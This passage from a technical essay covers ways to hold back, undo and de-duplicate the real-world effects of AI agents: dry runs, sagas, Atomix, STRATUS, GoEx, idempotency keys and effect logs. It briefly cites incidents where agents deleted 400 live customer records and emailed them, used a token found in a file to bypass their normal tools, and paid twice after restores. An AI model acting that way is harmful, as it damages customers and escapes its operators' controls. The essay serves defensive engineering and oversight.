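It would not have stopped the 400 emails, because the agent sent them with a credential whose only purpose was emailing customers.

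## Holding effects back until they can become final

The shop could have discarded the 400 emails only while they were still on its own mail server. Strom and Yemini's printer rule similarly holds output back to guard against crashes. To guard against an agent's mistakes, an operator needs a way to hold effects back and a different condition for releasing them.

### Previews, copies and delays

A *dry run* lists the changes a command would make without making them. AWS offers dry runs for some of its commands, and so does Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that other services should offer them too, so that people can review and approve an agent's changes before they take effect.

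At 15:00, a dry run would have listed 400 customers to delete and 400 emails to send. An employee could have learned very little from customer numbers alone, but if the list had also shown the date of each customer's last order, she would probably have seen at a glance that these weren't test accounts.

Once she approves the list, the harness has to act on exactly that list. If it reruns the model on the task, the model may select different customers. The harness should also skip any record that has changed since the preview.

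A dry run checks each command against unchanged data, so it works poorly when one step depends on another. If an agent merges two duplicate accounts and then corrects the merged account's address, the dry run can't check the correction because the merged account doesn't exist yet. A *staging copy* solves this by letting the agent work on a copy of the database, with a stand-in for the mail service. A program then lists the differences between the copy and the original.

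Getting the changes back into the live database is difficult because it gains 20 orders an hour. If the agent works on the copy for an hour and the shop then replaces the live database with it, the shop loses 20 orders. The shop has to transfer only the agent's changes and stop wherever somebody has changed the same record in the meantime. The copy must also be separate from the original, unlike the test folder whose junctions led Claude Code to 48,000 live files.

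With a delay, the agent works on the live system, but its actions take effect later. Suppose the mail server holds each of the agent's messages for 30 minutes. An employee who notices a mistake within that time can empty the queue. Because the messages go out unless someone stops them, a delay needs an alarm, for example when more than 20 messages are waiting. The delay also makes every customer wait half an hour longer for an answer, even though the great majority of the emails are fine.

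Cancelling only the emails would leave 400 customers with deleted accounts and no notice. The shop would do better to treat the deletions and emails as one group that becomes final together or not at all. For changes inside one database, an ordinary transaction does this. The harness can keep the transaction open until the agent has finished and someone has looked at the result, then commit or abort it.

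While a transaction is open, the database usually locks the records it touches, so others have to wait to use them. If the model needs 0.7 seconds for each of 800 calls, the task takes more than nine minutes, and any of the 400 customers who tries to order something may have to wait that long. Large transactions also cause *deadlocks*, in which two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis that found that deadlocks increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes them 16 times as frequent. And no database transaction can include a hotel's booking system or a customer's mailbox.

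### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones that commit separately. They called the series a *saga*. Each step T has a compensating step C, which offsets it if the saga can't finish. For a saga of n steps, the database system guarantees one of two outcomes:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to stop after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each step releases its locks before the whole sequence ends, so other work can continue between steps.

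Compensation reverses a change in the current data instead of restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations and a saga adds one, making 101. Another customer then reserves a seat, making 102. If the saga now fails, writing back the original 100 would drop the other customer's reservation from the count, so the compensating step must subtract one, which gives 101. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* notes that the result may still differ from what would have happened if the original transaction had never run. For instance, while the saga held the seat, someone may have found the flight full and booked with another airline.

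A saga works well for a hotel booking. If the agent reserves a room and then can't get a flight, it cancels the room and the hotel can sell it again, though the hotel may charge a fee. WSO2, a software company, warns that its compensation method for agents, Robust Agent Compensation, doesn't account for such costs, so the operator has to allow for them when planning.

Sagas fail for email because the only compensating step is another email. If the agent confirms the trip and then can't get the flight, it can write again to apologise, but the traveller may already have paid for a taxi to the airport. Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge this limit. Other transactions may see the effects of an unfinished saga, and the system does not notify them when it compensates.

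Putting the email last helps in a fixed workflow, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the harness can't determine from an email call whether another booking will follow.

A saga also compensates only when something reports a failure. WSO2 concedes that its method doesn't detect steps that run properly but do the wrong thing. At the shop, all 800 calls succeeded, so nothing would have triggered a saga to reverse any of them.

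### Who writes the compensating steps

Programmers traditionally write a saga's compensating steps in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this job to a language model. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. After a person approves the itinerary, the model designs the workflow. For each booking, it writes one agent to make the booking and another to compensate for it. A separate validation agent checks the outputs. If a booking fails, the software works out which other bookings depend on it, cancels them in reverse order, checks the result and replans that part of the trip.

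This saves programming and can cover workflows that nobody foresaw, but a model can then make mistakes in the recovery as well as in the original task. If it misreads the hotel's cancellation policy, the compensating step will be wrong, and a validator built on a similar model may miss the error for the same reason.

The experiments don't show how often that happens, because they used scheduling puzzles, not real bookings. In one puzzle, friends were collecting people from an airport before a wedding when a traffic accident at 13:00 tripled journey times. DeepSeek R1, working alone, sent a driver to the airport at 13:05, although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. This is a good reason to keep a log of completed actions outside the model, as SagaLLM does, because a model can't reliably cancel bookings that it tracks incorrectly.

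Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also describe the plan by OpenAI's o1 as feasible, if coarse. They compare individual schedules and don't report success rates over repeated trials. Kang and colleagues later tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's register of compensating actions in their customer-service simulations. The adaptation raised average task scores in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and industry, although these scores don't measure prevented harm.

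*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that undoes failed repairs without using the language model. Separate agents detect, diagnose and try to fix faults in cloud systems, while the software records the state before each change on a stack. If a fix fails, an undo agent uses the stack to reverse the changes, from latest to earliest. Chen and colleagues describe this agent as "arguably not intelligent", which is an advantage here because it cannot improvise.

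The software blocks any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup disk. Each attempt at a fix may contain at most 20 commands, and only one agent may make changes at a time. The agents also do dry runs of commands where they can.

To decide whether to keep a fix, STRATUS compares a severity score before and after:

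severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breached service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w set how much each kind of problem counts. In one example, a software upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 while programs are stopped, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the score returns to 15. As long as the undo is exact, the system never ends an attempt worse than it began, though it may get worse during the attempt.

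With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated faults when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. It fixed 3 when Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing the failed attempt, and 2 when they allowed only one attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference is large and has a plausible cause, since failed repairs leave new damage behind. In eight problems from another set, STRATUS cleared the simulated faults by restarting the affected programs, but many real faults would persist after a restart.

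The severity score works when a server has stopped working, but it would not have caught the shop's mistake. Deleting 400 real customers sets off no alert and leaves every machine running normally, so STRATUS would have kept the change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an action is still hard to undo perfectly when it affects anything outside the system.

### Atomix, step by step

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with holding effects back. The system sits between the agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes an *adapter* of about 17 lines of code that lists the records a call touches, assigns the call a reversibility class and defines how to compensate for it.

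Suppose an agent has to reserve a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, then email a confirmation to the traveller. Atomix groups these four actions and handles them as follows.

1. **Record the effects.** Atomix lets the three reservations go ahead at once, because it can cancel them, and the agent receives real booking references. It holds the email back and tells the agent that the message is in a queue. For each call, it records what the agent read and what the call changes. Some other effects, such as writing a local file, can also wait until the end.

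2. **Close the group.** When every call has returned, the harness declares the group complete, which Mohammadi and colleagues call *sealing*. If a further effect turns up afterwards, Atomix aborts the group. Sealing solves the saga's problem of not knowing which step is last.

3. **Check for earlier conflicting work.** Another agent may be changing the same booking. Atomix numbers groups in order and keeps a marker, or *frontier*, for each record. If the holiday group is number 8, it must wait until the markers for all its records have reached 8. A record's marker can reach 8 only when every lower-numbered group that touches the record has finished. Groups working on other bookings don't hold it up.

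4. **Check that what the agent read is still true.** If the agent read an arrival date of 3 June and group 7 then changed it to 4 June, Atomix aborts group 8 and tries again with the new date. The email with the old date never leaves. The operator can add a check of its own here, such as a spending limit or a person's approval.

5. **Release or abort.** If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email and accepts the reservations as final. If the flight has failed, it cancels the car and the hotel and throws the email away.

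The rule in step 3 is

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that group T has read or changed,

where e(T) is the group's place in the order. A simple lock on the whole workflow would also prevent conflicts, but it would make unrelated groups wait for each other. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on unrelated orders. The lock caused an average wait of 45 milliseconds, which rose to 2.4 seconds with 64 agents, and Atomix caused no wait in either case. When four agents tried to cancel and change the same orders without protection, they made about five conflicting changes per run. Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

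The reservations are harder to undo cleanly than the email. The hotel sees its reservation immediately, so it may turn away someone else who wanted the last room, and cancelling later won't bring that person back. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, Atomix reports the loss to the operator as unresolved.

### Testing Atomix with faults and invalid emails

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery on 30 simulated retail tasks using GPT-4.1. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of going wrong. Some calls failed before doing anything, some took effect but returned an error, and others timed out or ran twice. Compensating steps could fail too. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no duplicate or half-finished effects.

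In a separate test, the agent's workflow included an email to a real receiving service, which kept everything it received. In 500 trials, the group failed or lost its justification before the email was due to go out, with 100 trials for each of five causes, such as a failed tool, an outdated reading or a veto. In another 500 trials, the email was valid.

| Approach | How it works | Clean successes with 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
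|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Holds irreversible effects until the group can settle | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | Restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | Compensates after a failure | 7% | 400 |
| Try, confirm, cancel | Gives each tool separate calls to prepare, confirm and cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | Locks records and logs changes so that it can reverse them | 3% | 0 |
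| No protection | Runs every call immediately | 0% | 500 |

Every approach sent all 500 valid emails, so none got a low number by blocking mail in general. Two other approaches in the fault test scored 3% and 7%.

In the fault test, Atomix completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is a statistical tie. A larger comparison, with 114 runs and 10% faults, was also too close to separate them, at 67 against 61. With no faults, Atomix finished 6 of 10 tasks, so many of its failures probably come from the model and not from the tools.

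How much Atomix helps also depends on whether faults come in bursts. With independent faults in 10% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 73% of runs and the unprotected agent in 27%. When Mohammadi and colleagues made faults arrive in bursts of three, at a similar overall rate, the figures were 67% and 60%. Real outages often come in bursts, so Atomix may help much less with finishing tasks than the 30% test suggests.

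The email test is better evidence for holding effects back. Replaying from a checkpoint can finish a task, but it sent 200 emails that should never have gone out. A saga did worse because it had no way to compensate for an email once it was sent. The two other approaches that sent no unwanted emails also held them back, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with Atomix's 17. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing versions themselves, so the table compares methods, not commercial products.

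Mohammadi and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.74%, even with no failures in 500 trials. More importantly, "invalid" in this test means that something had already given Atomix a reason to abort. The test didn't measure whether Atomix could recognise a wrong email in a group that otherwise went smoothly. The researchers tested that separately with 22 groups whose contents made no sense. Atomix let all of them through, but stopped them all when the researchers added a check on the contents in step 4.

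At the shop, Atomix alone would have changed very little. It would have held the 400 emails until the last call returned, found no conflict, and sent them all. With a rule that no group may delete a customer who has ordered in the past year, Atomix would have discarded the emails and restored the 400 records, provided the deletions used archive mode. An engineer can write the rule in a few minutes, but she has to think of it beforehand. Because Atomix holds the effects back, it can check such a rule against all 800 calls at once, whereas a check on each call would cover only one ordinary deletion at a time.

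### What Atomix assumes

Atomix controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, so credentials still need to be narrow. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and sent its command directly to Railway, and an adapter around its usual tools would not have intercepted that command.

The adapters also have to be right. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

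| Mistake in the adapter or harness | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Names too many records | No harm, though other groups may wait longer |
| Names too few records | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives an effect the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
| Has no compensating step | 35 irreversible effects escaped, with an alert |
| Moves the frontier too early | 200 groups settled in the wrong order |
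| Never moves the frontier | 200 groups waited indefinitely |

In the email test, labelling the email as reversible let 300 of the 500 invalid messages be sent. Such labelling mistakes are easy to make, as the misleading hints on some MCP tools show. A developer who is unsure should choose the stricter class and name more records than necessary, because the only downside is a delay.

Even with perfect adapters, Atomix can't guarantee that several irreversible effects all happen or none do. It sends 400 emails one after another, so if the mail server fails permanently after 150, 150 customers have received the message and 250 haven't. Atomix stops and records which ones went out, but it can't do more unless the mail service offers a way to prepare all the messages and confirm them together.

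The Atomix prototype runs as a single process on one computer. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every duplicate after a crash, a problem that arises when the system restarts. Atomix adds only about 8 microseconds to each step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds.

Evidence from working businesses is scarce for this group of methods. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, found that support for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and found only one study of agent applications in production. According to *Always-On Agents*, researchers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well an agent recovers, and they haven't agreed on what counts as a recovered agent. *UndoBench* (2026) tries to measure recovery with 36 workflows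 and 36 faults that occur at different points before and after an outside system has changed.

### Acting first and judging the result

In April 2024, Patil and colleagues made an early case for the opposite order, in which the model acts first and a person then checks the outcome. They call this "post-facto validation". They argue that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge the action beforehand, especially when the model has written code. To make the risk tolerable, they propose providing an undo for every action that allows it and limiting the harm that the remaining actions can do, which they call *damage confinement*. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the model access to her bank account.

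The program GoEx offers two kinds of undo. With versioning, it keeps a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or uses Git to save earlier versions of files. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but an open transaction makes other users of the database wait. With reversal, the change takes effect at once and a language model writes a command to undo it. Nobody has to wait, but the command may be wrong.

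GoEx therefore tests the model's undo command first. In an isolated container, it runs the action and the undo on a small database, also written by the model, and shows the user the result. This test will catch an undo that doesn't work, but it may miss one that erases a colleague's later edit, as some undo procedures did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, because nobody else is editing the small database. For calls to outside services, GoEx records whether each undo worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". One failed undo may be acceptable for a chat message, but not for the customer table. Developers who need more certainty can supply the undo commands themselves and restrict the model to actions that have one.

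GoEx's damage confinement is cruder. It gives the model only the credentials for services mentioned in the user's request, and by default it finds these by searching the request for each service's name. The model would therefore get Slack credentials even if the request ended "but don't post this on Slack". Developers can substitute a better rule. Patil and colleagues present GoEx as a design with open questions and report no measurements of how often its undo works.

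They don't claim that judging afterwards is always better. To find out whether a cake is good, they suggest, it makes more sense to taste it than to read the recipe, but with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditors worked. A rough calculation shows where the line falls. Let b be the time a person needs to check an action beforehand, a the time to check its result, p the error rate and u the cost of undoing an error, including any harm done before someone notices. Acting first is cheaper when

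a + p × u < b

Suppose an employee needs 30 seconds to judge a proposed edit to a customer note, because she has to look up the record, and 10 seconds to judge the finished note. If the agent garbles one note in 10,000 and each takes 10 minutes to repair, letting the agent edit first and checking afterward takes an average of 10.06 seconds per note, including repairs. For 200 notes a day, that is about 34 minutes of work, compared with 100 minutes if she reviews each edit beforehand. She has to read the finished notes before the warehouse acts on them, or the repairs will include dealing with parcels sent to the wrong address.

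The balance changes for an email to a customer. Reading the email takes as long after the shop sends it as before, so a equals b and sending it unread saves no time.

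## Restarting an agent without repeating its effects

An agent can also repeat a correct action by mistake. If its software crashes just after a payment and restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the payment, the restored state has no record of it, and the agent may pay again. Holding effects back, as Atomix does, doesn't rule this out, because the software can crash right after releasing them.

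### How one payment becomes two

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference for the payment, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then asks another service for a receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes. Its software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored conversation has no record of the payment, so the agent pays Bob again, this time with a different reference. Because the reference is different, the bank treats the request as a new payment. Bob has now received $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Somebody who stands to gain could cause such a crash on purpose, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a rare accident.

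This is another instance of the output commit problem, and payment companies have long had a good remedy for it. An *idempotency key* is a reference that a program sends with a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Suppose a program with no language model in it has to pay Bob. It generates a key, saves it to disk and sends it with the request. The bank pays Bob and stores the result under that key. If the program crashes before the reply arrives, it restarts, reads the key from disk and sends the same request again. The bank recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying a second time.

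*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format for these keys. Under the draft, if the repeat arrives while the bank is still working on the original, the bank should return a "conflict" error and the program should wait. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the bank should reject the request. The draft lists Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and Square among the companies that already use such keys, though the details differ.

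The remedy works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. In the example, the model wrote the reference itself after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it and the model made up another. The model's nondeterminism, which Zheng and colleagues blame, is only part of the explanation, because an ordinary program would also pay twice if it generated a random key after the checkpoint and failed to save it. Programmers know to save the key before sending the request, but a model that has to fill in a "reference" field can keep the key only in its conversation, which the restore rolls back.

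To test this, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised repeated references. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, the worst possible place. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. With so few runs, the true rate after a restore could be as low as 74%. The experiment shows that the restore causes the duplicates, but it doesn't measure how often businesses suffer them.

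Some evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls across 12 frameworks and products for building or running agents. Users of CrewAI reported teams of agents that ran twice and sent emails again. Users of n8n reported repeated charges after retries, and users of Claude Code reported a tool that ran twice after they had approved it once. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Not all of the reports involve a restore, and nobody knows how many runs succeeded for each reported failure.

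Restoring an agent does not always repeat its effects. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a live test in which an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit made one charge and did not charge again after a new process restored its saved session. In LangGraph, a stray second command to resume didn't repeat a tool call that had already run, but starting a new branch from an earlier checkpoint broke the rule that an effect should happen once. The outcome probably depends on whether the restored state includes a record of the effect.

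Agents also repeat actions when nobody has restored the system. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recorded runs of agents that write short programs to shop, pay and send messages in simulated apps. A program might put a lamp in the cart, save an address and then fail while placing the order. The agent sees the error, rewrites the program and runs it again, even though the lamp is already in the cart. In 70.6% of the 1,897 cases where a program failed after making at least one change, the agent repeated those changes.

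Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov took a sample of recoveries and compared the apps' databases before and after. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries did harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries behind that estimate, 20 duplicated something, 4 deleted data and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agents had repaired none of this damage by the end of their runs. Most of the models were old, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from a single shopping app. The 24.6% may therefore not carry over to current agents, but an ordinary programming error is enough to cause this kind of failure.

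### Five things a restore can get wrong

A forgotten payment is one of several faults that a restore can introduce even when it works as designed. Wu and colleagues defined five such faults and measured how often each appeared in 1,735 runs (347 tasks in each of five checkpoint systems).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent checks a settings file and notes that it passed. After a crash, the note survives, but the file is a fresh, unchecked one | 67.2% |
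| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation includes a passed test, but the files date from before the fix | 28.2% |
| Outdated view of the world | Something outside has changed since the checkpoint | A saved list of recipients still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| Different behaviour on replay | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result, without anything to reconcile the two | A random selection of tests finds a defect. After the restore, another selection misses it | 67.7% |
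| Forgotten external effect | The effect remains but the agent's record of it is gone | The agent creates an access key, forgets it and creates another. The old one stays active and nobody keeps track of it | 2.3% |

In the payment to Bob, the agent had forgotten an external effect, the transfer, and then behaved differently on replay by writing a new reference.

To get these figures, Wu and colleagues let an agent finish each task, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and reran the remaining steps where necessary. Language models then looked for differences that could make the task fail or change its outcome. Manual checks confirmed 98.7% of the reported failures by this definition. A run counts as a failure if the restore made a harmful outcome possible, even if no harm followed, so the 67% figures don't mean that two thirds of restores end badly.

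The 2.3% for forgotten effects is low because few of the tasks changed anything lasting on an outside service. Most had agents edit local files, query test databases or move around a simulated household. The shop's agent issues refunds and writes to customers all day, so that figure is almost useless for estimating the shop's risk. The ten duplicates in ten runs are a more relevant warning.

Saving more of the agent's own system helped with faults inside it. E2B, which saves a whole machine, had no missing or inconsistent internal state in any of its 347 runs. LangGraph, which does not save the agent's files, had missing state in 86% of runs. But even with E2B, the agent behaved differently on replay in half the runs.

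Inconsistent checkpoints occurred only in Cline and Hermes, two agents that save project files, and affected about 70% of their runs. Cline lets a user restore the files without the conversation, or the conversation without the files. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old that version is. Users of either agent should make sure that the files and the conversation come from the same moment, or start a new conversation.

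Vague wording in the agent's notes causes some of the mismatches with the outside world. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in the runs, most often "now" and "current state", that depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint. If the shop's agent notes at 23:50 that it must "refund today's cancelled orders", then crashes and restarts at 00:10, it will look for cancellations on the wrong day. A note with the date and the order numbers would still be correct after the restart.

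### Recording an effect before or after it happens

Saving a checkpoint immediately after a payment can still leave the payment unrecorded, because the bank and the agent's software can't save their records in the same instant, and a failure can always occur between the two. Wu and colleagues tested both possible orders, action first and record first, on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. In each one they caused a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

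When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, because the restarted agent found no record and could act again, for example by paying Bob twice. When it recorded the action as complete before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, because the restarted agent found the record and skipped an action that had never happened, so Bob would not be paid at all. The rates are this high because the failure always happened between the two steps. In practice that gap may last a fraction of a second, but changing the order doesn't remove it.

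Updating the record before the call and updating it after the call both fail because the record has only two values, done and not done. If the system crashes between the call and the update, the outcome is unknown, and neither value represents that. A better record has one entry for the intention, written before the call, and another for the outcome, written after it. If the harness restarts and finds an intention without an outcome, it has to find out what happened before it does anything else.

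### Paying an invoice once

Suppose the $500 settles Bob's invoice 2041, and the bank accepts idempotency keys. In the following procedure, ordinary code in the harness handles the key and the record and decides whether to retry.

1. The agent asks to pay invoice 2041. Its tool call contains only the invoice number, and the harness looks up the amount and the recipient in the company's records.
2. The harness derives a key from the invoice, such as `invoice-2041-payment`. It writes the key, the amount, the recipient and the word "started" to an *effect log*, a list of outside effects that no restore ever rolls back.
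3. The harness sends the bank the request, the key and the approval for this payment. The bank pays Bob and marks the approval as spent.
4. The harness adds "paid" and the bank's own payment number to the log, and only then passes the result to the agent.
5. After any restart, the harness reads the log before it carries out a payment. If it finds an outcome, it gives the agent that outcome and sends nothing. If it finds only "started", it asks the bank what happened. If the bank has no record of a payment, the harness sends the same request with the same key.

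The agent itself may have gone back to a checkpoint from before the payment and may ask to pay Bob again. Whatever it remembers, Bob gets $500:

| Moment of the crash | Effect log | Bank | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | No entry | No payment | The harness starts from the beginning |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | "Started" | No payment | The harness asks, then sends the request with the same key, and the bank pays |
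| After the bank pays, before its reply arrives | "Started" | $500 paid | The harness asks and records the payment |
| After step 4 | "Paid" | $500 paid | The harness returns the recorded result |

An engineer can test all four rows with a stand-in for the bank. She stops the harness at each point, restores the agent to the earlier checkpoint, lets it continue and counts the payments. The stand-in should also hold a request for a few minutes, since a test with instant answers will miss the hardest case.

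Models handle keys better than the payment to Bob suggests, as long as they still remember them. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services with deliberate network faults. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried while the earlier request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key, 68% produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both led to duplicates.

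These agents could look up the key they had used because they kept their conversation throughout, but an agent restored to a point before the payment can't. Even a model that can see the right key may pick the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the valid key for a request that had timed out, together with a useless second key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions under each label. A stronger model reduces this risk, but the harness can avoid it with little extra work by handling the key without the model.

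Trofimov and Novikov also let a model supply the identifiers, in a pilot with 17 cases and one small open model. Recoveries did harm in 6 cases without the identifiers and in 5 with them. The identifiers helped little because the model tended to give the repeated operation a new one. The pilot is tiny, but they also cite an experiment by members of the Atomix team in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

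Code can also produce the wrong key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the full content of the request and a block of time. With hour-long blocks, a payment at 14:59 and its retry at 15:01 get different keys. The key also changes if the restored model words the payment's description differently.

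A key based on content alone can also mistake separate actions for duplicates. For example, two invoices from Bob for $500 each would look like one payment. Trofimov and Novikov checked their recorded runs and found that such keys would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the code compared requests. But in 30 runs, the keys would also have matched changes that the task required, such as when an agent had emptied a cart and needed to put the same product back.

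The invoice number avoids both faults because it identifies the debt rather than the wording of the request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* similarly suggests deriving a key from something like the ID of a shopping cart. The harness could instead use a random key and save it in the log under the invoice number. A random key is harder for an outsider to guess, which matters if the service doesn't properly restrict who can look up a stored result, but it is useless if the company loses the log. For refunds, the shop could combine the order number with the refund request number, so that a customer who returns two lamps separately gets both refunds.

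Sometimes the company needs a second attempt, perhaps because Bob's account number was wrong and the bank rejected the payment. Stripe advises using a new key for a corrected request, but only after confirming that the original did not succeed and is no longer running. The harness could then switch to the key `invoice-2041-payment-2`, but the agent should not be able to make that change on its own.

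The effect log has to be stored outside every recovery boundary. If the shop kept it in the main database and loaded the 02:00 backup at 15:00, it would lose 13 hours of entries, and every refund issued since 02:00 would look as though it had never happened. A small separate database is enough. The agent's login should not be able to change the log, and the harness should only add entries. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's lessons from failed attempts outside its checkpoints for a similar reason, although its system doesn't deal with payments.

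Zheng and colleagues propose a more ambitious log, ACRFence, which would record every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the old entries. If the two calls meant the same thing, the agent would get the recorded reply. If they differed, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. Developers would not have to describe each tool in advance, which makes the idea attractive for an agent with hundreds of tools.

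They had not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. For a payment with an invoice number, ordinary code can make the same comparison with certainty. If the restored agent asks to pay invoice 2041 and the log already has a payment for that invoice, the request is a repeat.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the original key still protects the request, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A "not found" answer from the bank doesn't prove this, since the payment may still be on its way or may not have appeared in the bank's records yet. The harness therefore retries with the original key even after the bank has reported no payment.

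The protection ends when the service deletes the key. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in one version of its interface and uses a 30-day window in a newer one. If the outcome is still unclear after the 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The company should instead look up the payment, and contact Stripe if it still can't tell what happened. So if the harness crashes on Friday evening and an engineer restarts it on Monday, it must not simply resend the request. The effect log should include the time of the first attempt so that the harness can check how long ago it was.

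An action may also have succeeded even if the server returned an error. Stripe, for example, treats the outcome of a payment request as unknown after a "500" error, the general code for a server fault. Retrying with the same key only returns the stored error, so somebody has to look up the payment itself. This is much easier if the harness labeled the original request with the invoice number, as Stripe recommends.

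Mansoor and colleagues measured how much it helps an agent to check whether an action already took effect before retrying it. They gave an agent two simulated office tasks with frequent faults. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because they had told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each percentage is also based on only 25 runs.

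Li found that strong current models usually check on their own. When a request had succeeded but its reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Some ordinary software undermines this by automatically retrying failed requests before the model sees the error. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An operator should turn off automatic retries for any request that changes something and has no key.

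If a manager has approved one payment of $500, a restored agent may still hold the approval but have no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated approval service. The agent could reuse the approval in both attempts when the service checked only that it was genuine, but the service rejected every reuse when it kept a list of used approvals. The list belongs with the bank or the approval service, because a list in the agent's memory would be rolled back along with the agent.

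Making each approval single-use doesn't prevent a repeated action if the agent can get a new approval for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 transfer that the user confirms once, after which the system issues a single-use token. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, and a system that tracks only the old token issues a new one for the same confirmation. In 10,152 simulated runs with unclear outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

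Xu and colleagues therefore attach the limit to the user's confirmation. The system permanently records that the user approved one payment of $500 to Bob, and the record's status moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed". However many tokens the agent requests, they are all tied to this record and to one idempotency key. In 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software, the system produced no duplicates as long as the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates came back when the service ignored it.

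None of this prevents a payment that was wrong from the start. If the agent picks invoice 2014 instead of 2041, the harness will still pay the wrong invoice, though only once. Six of the 30 harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found were new mistakes of this sort, and no key would have fully prevented any of them.

### When the service has no key and no way to ask

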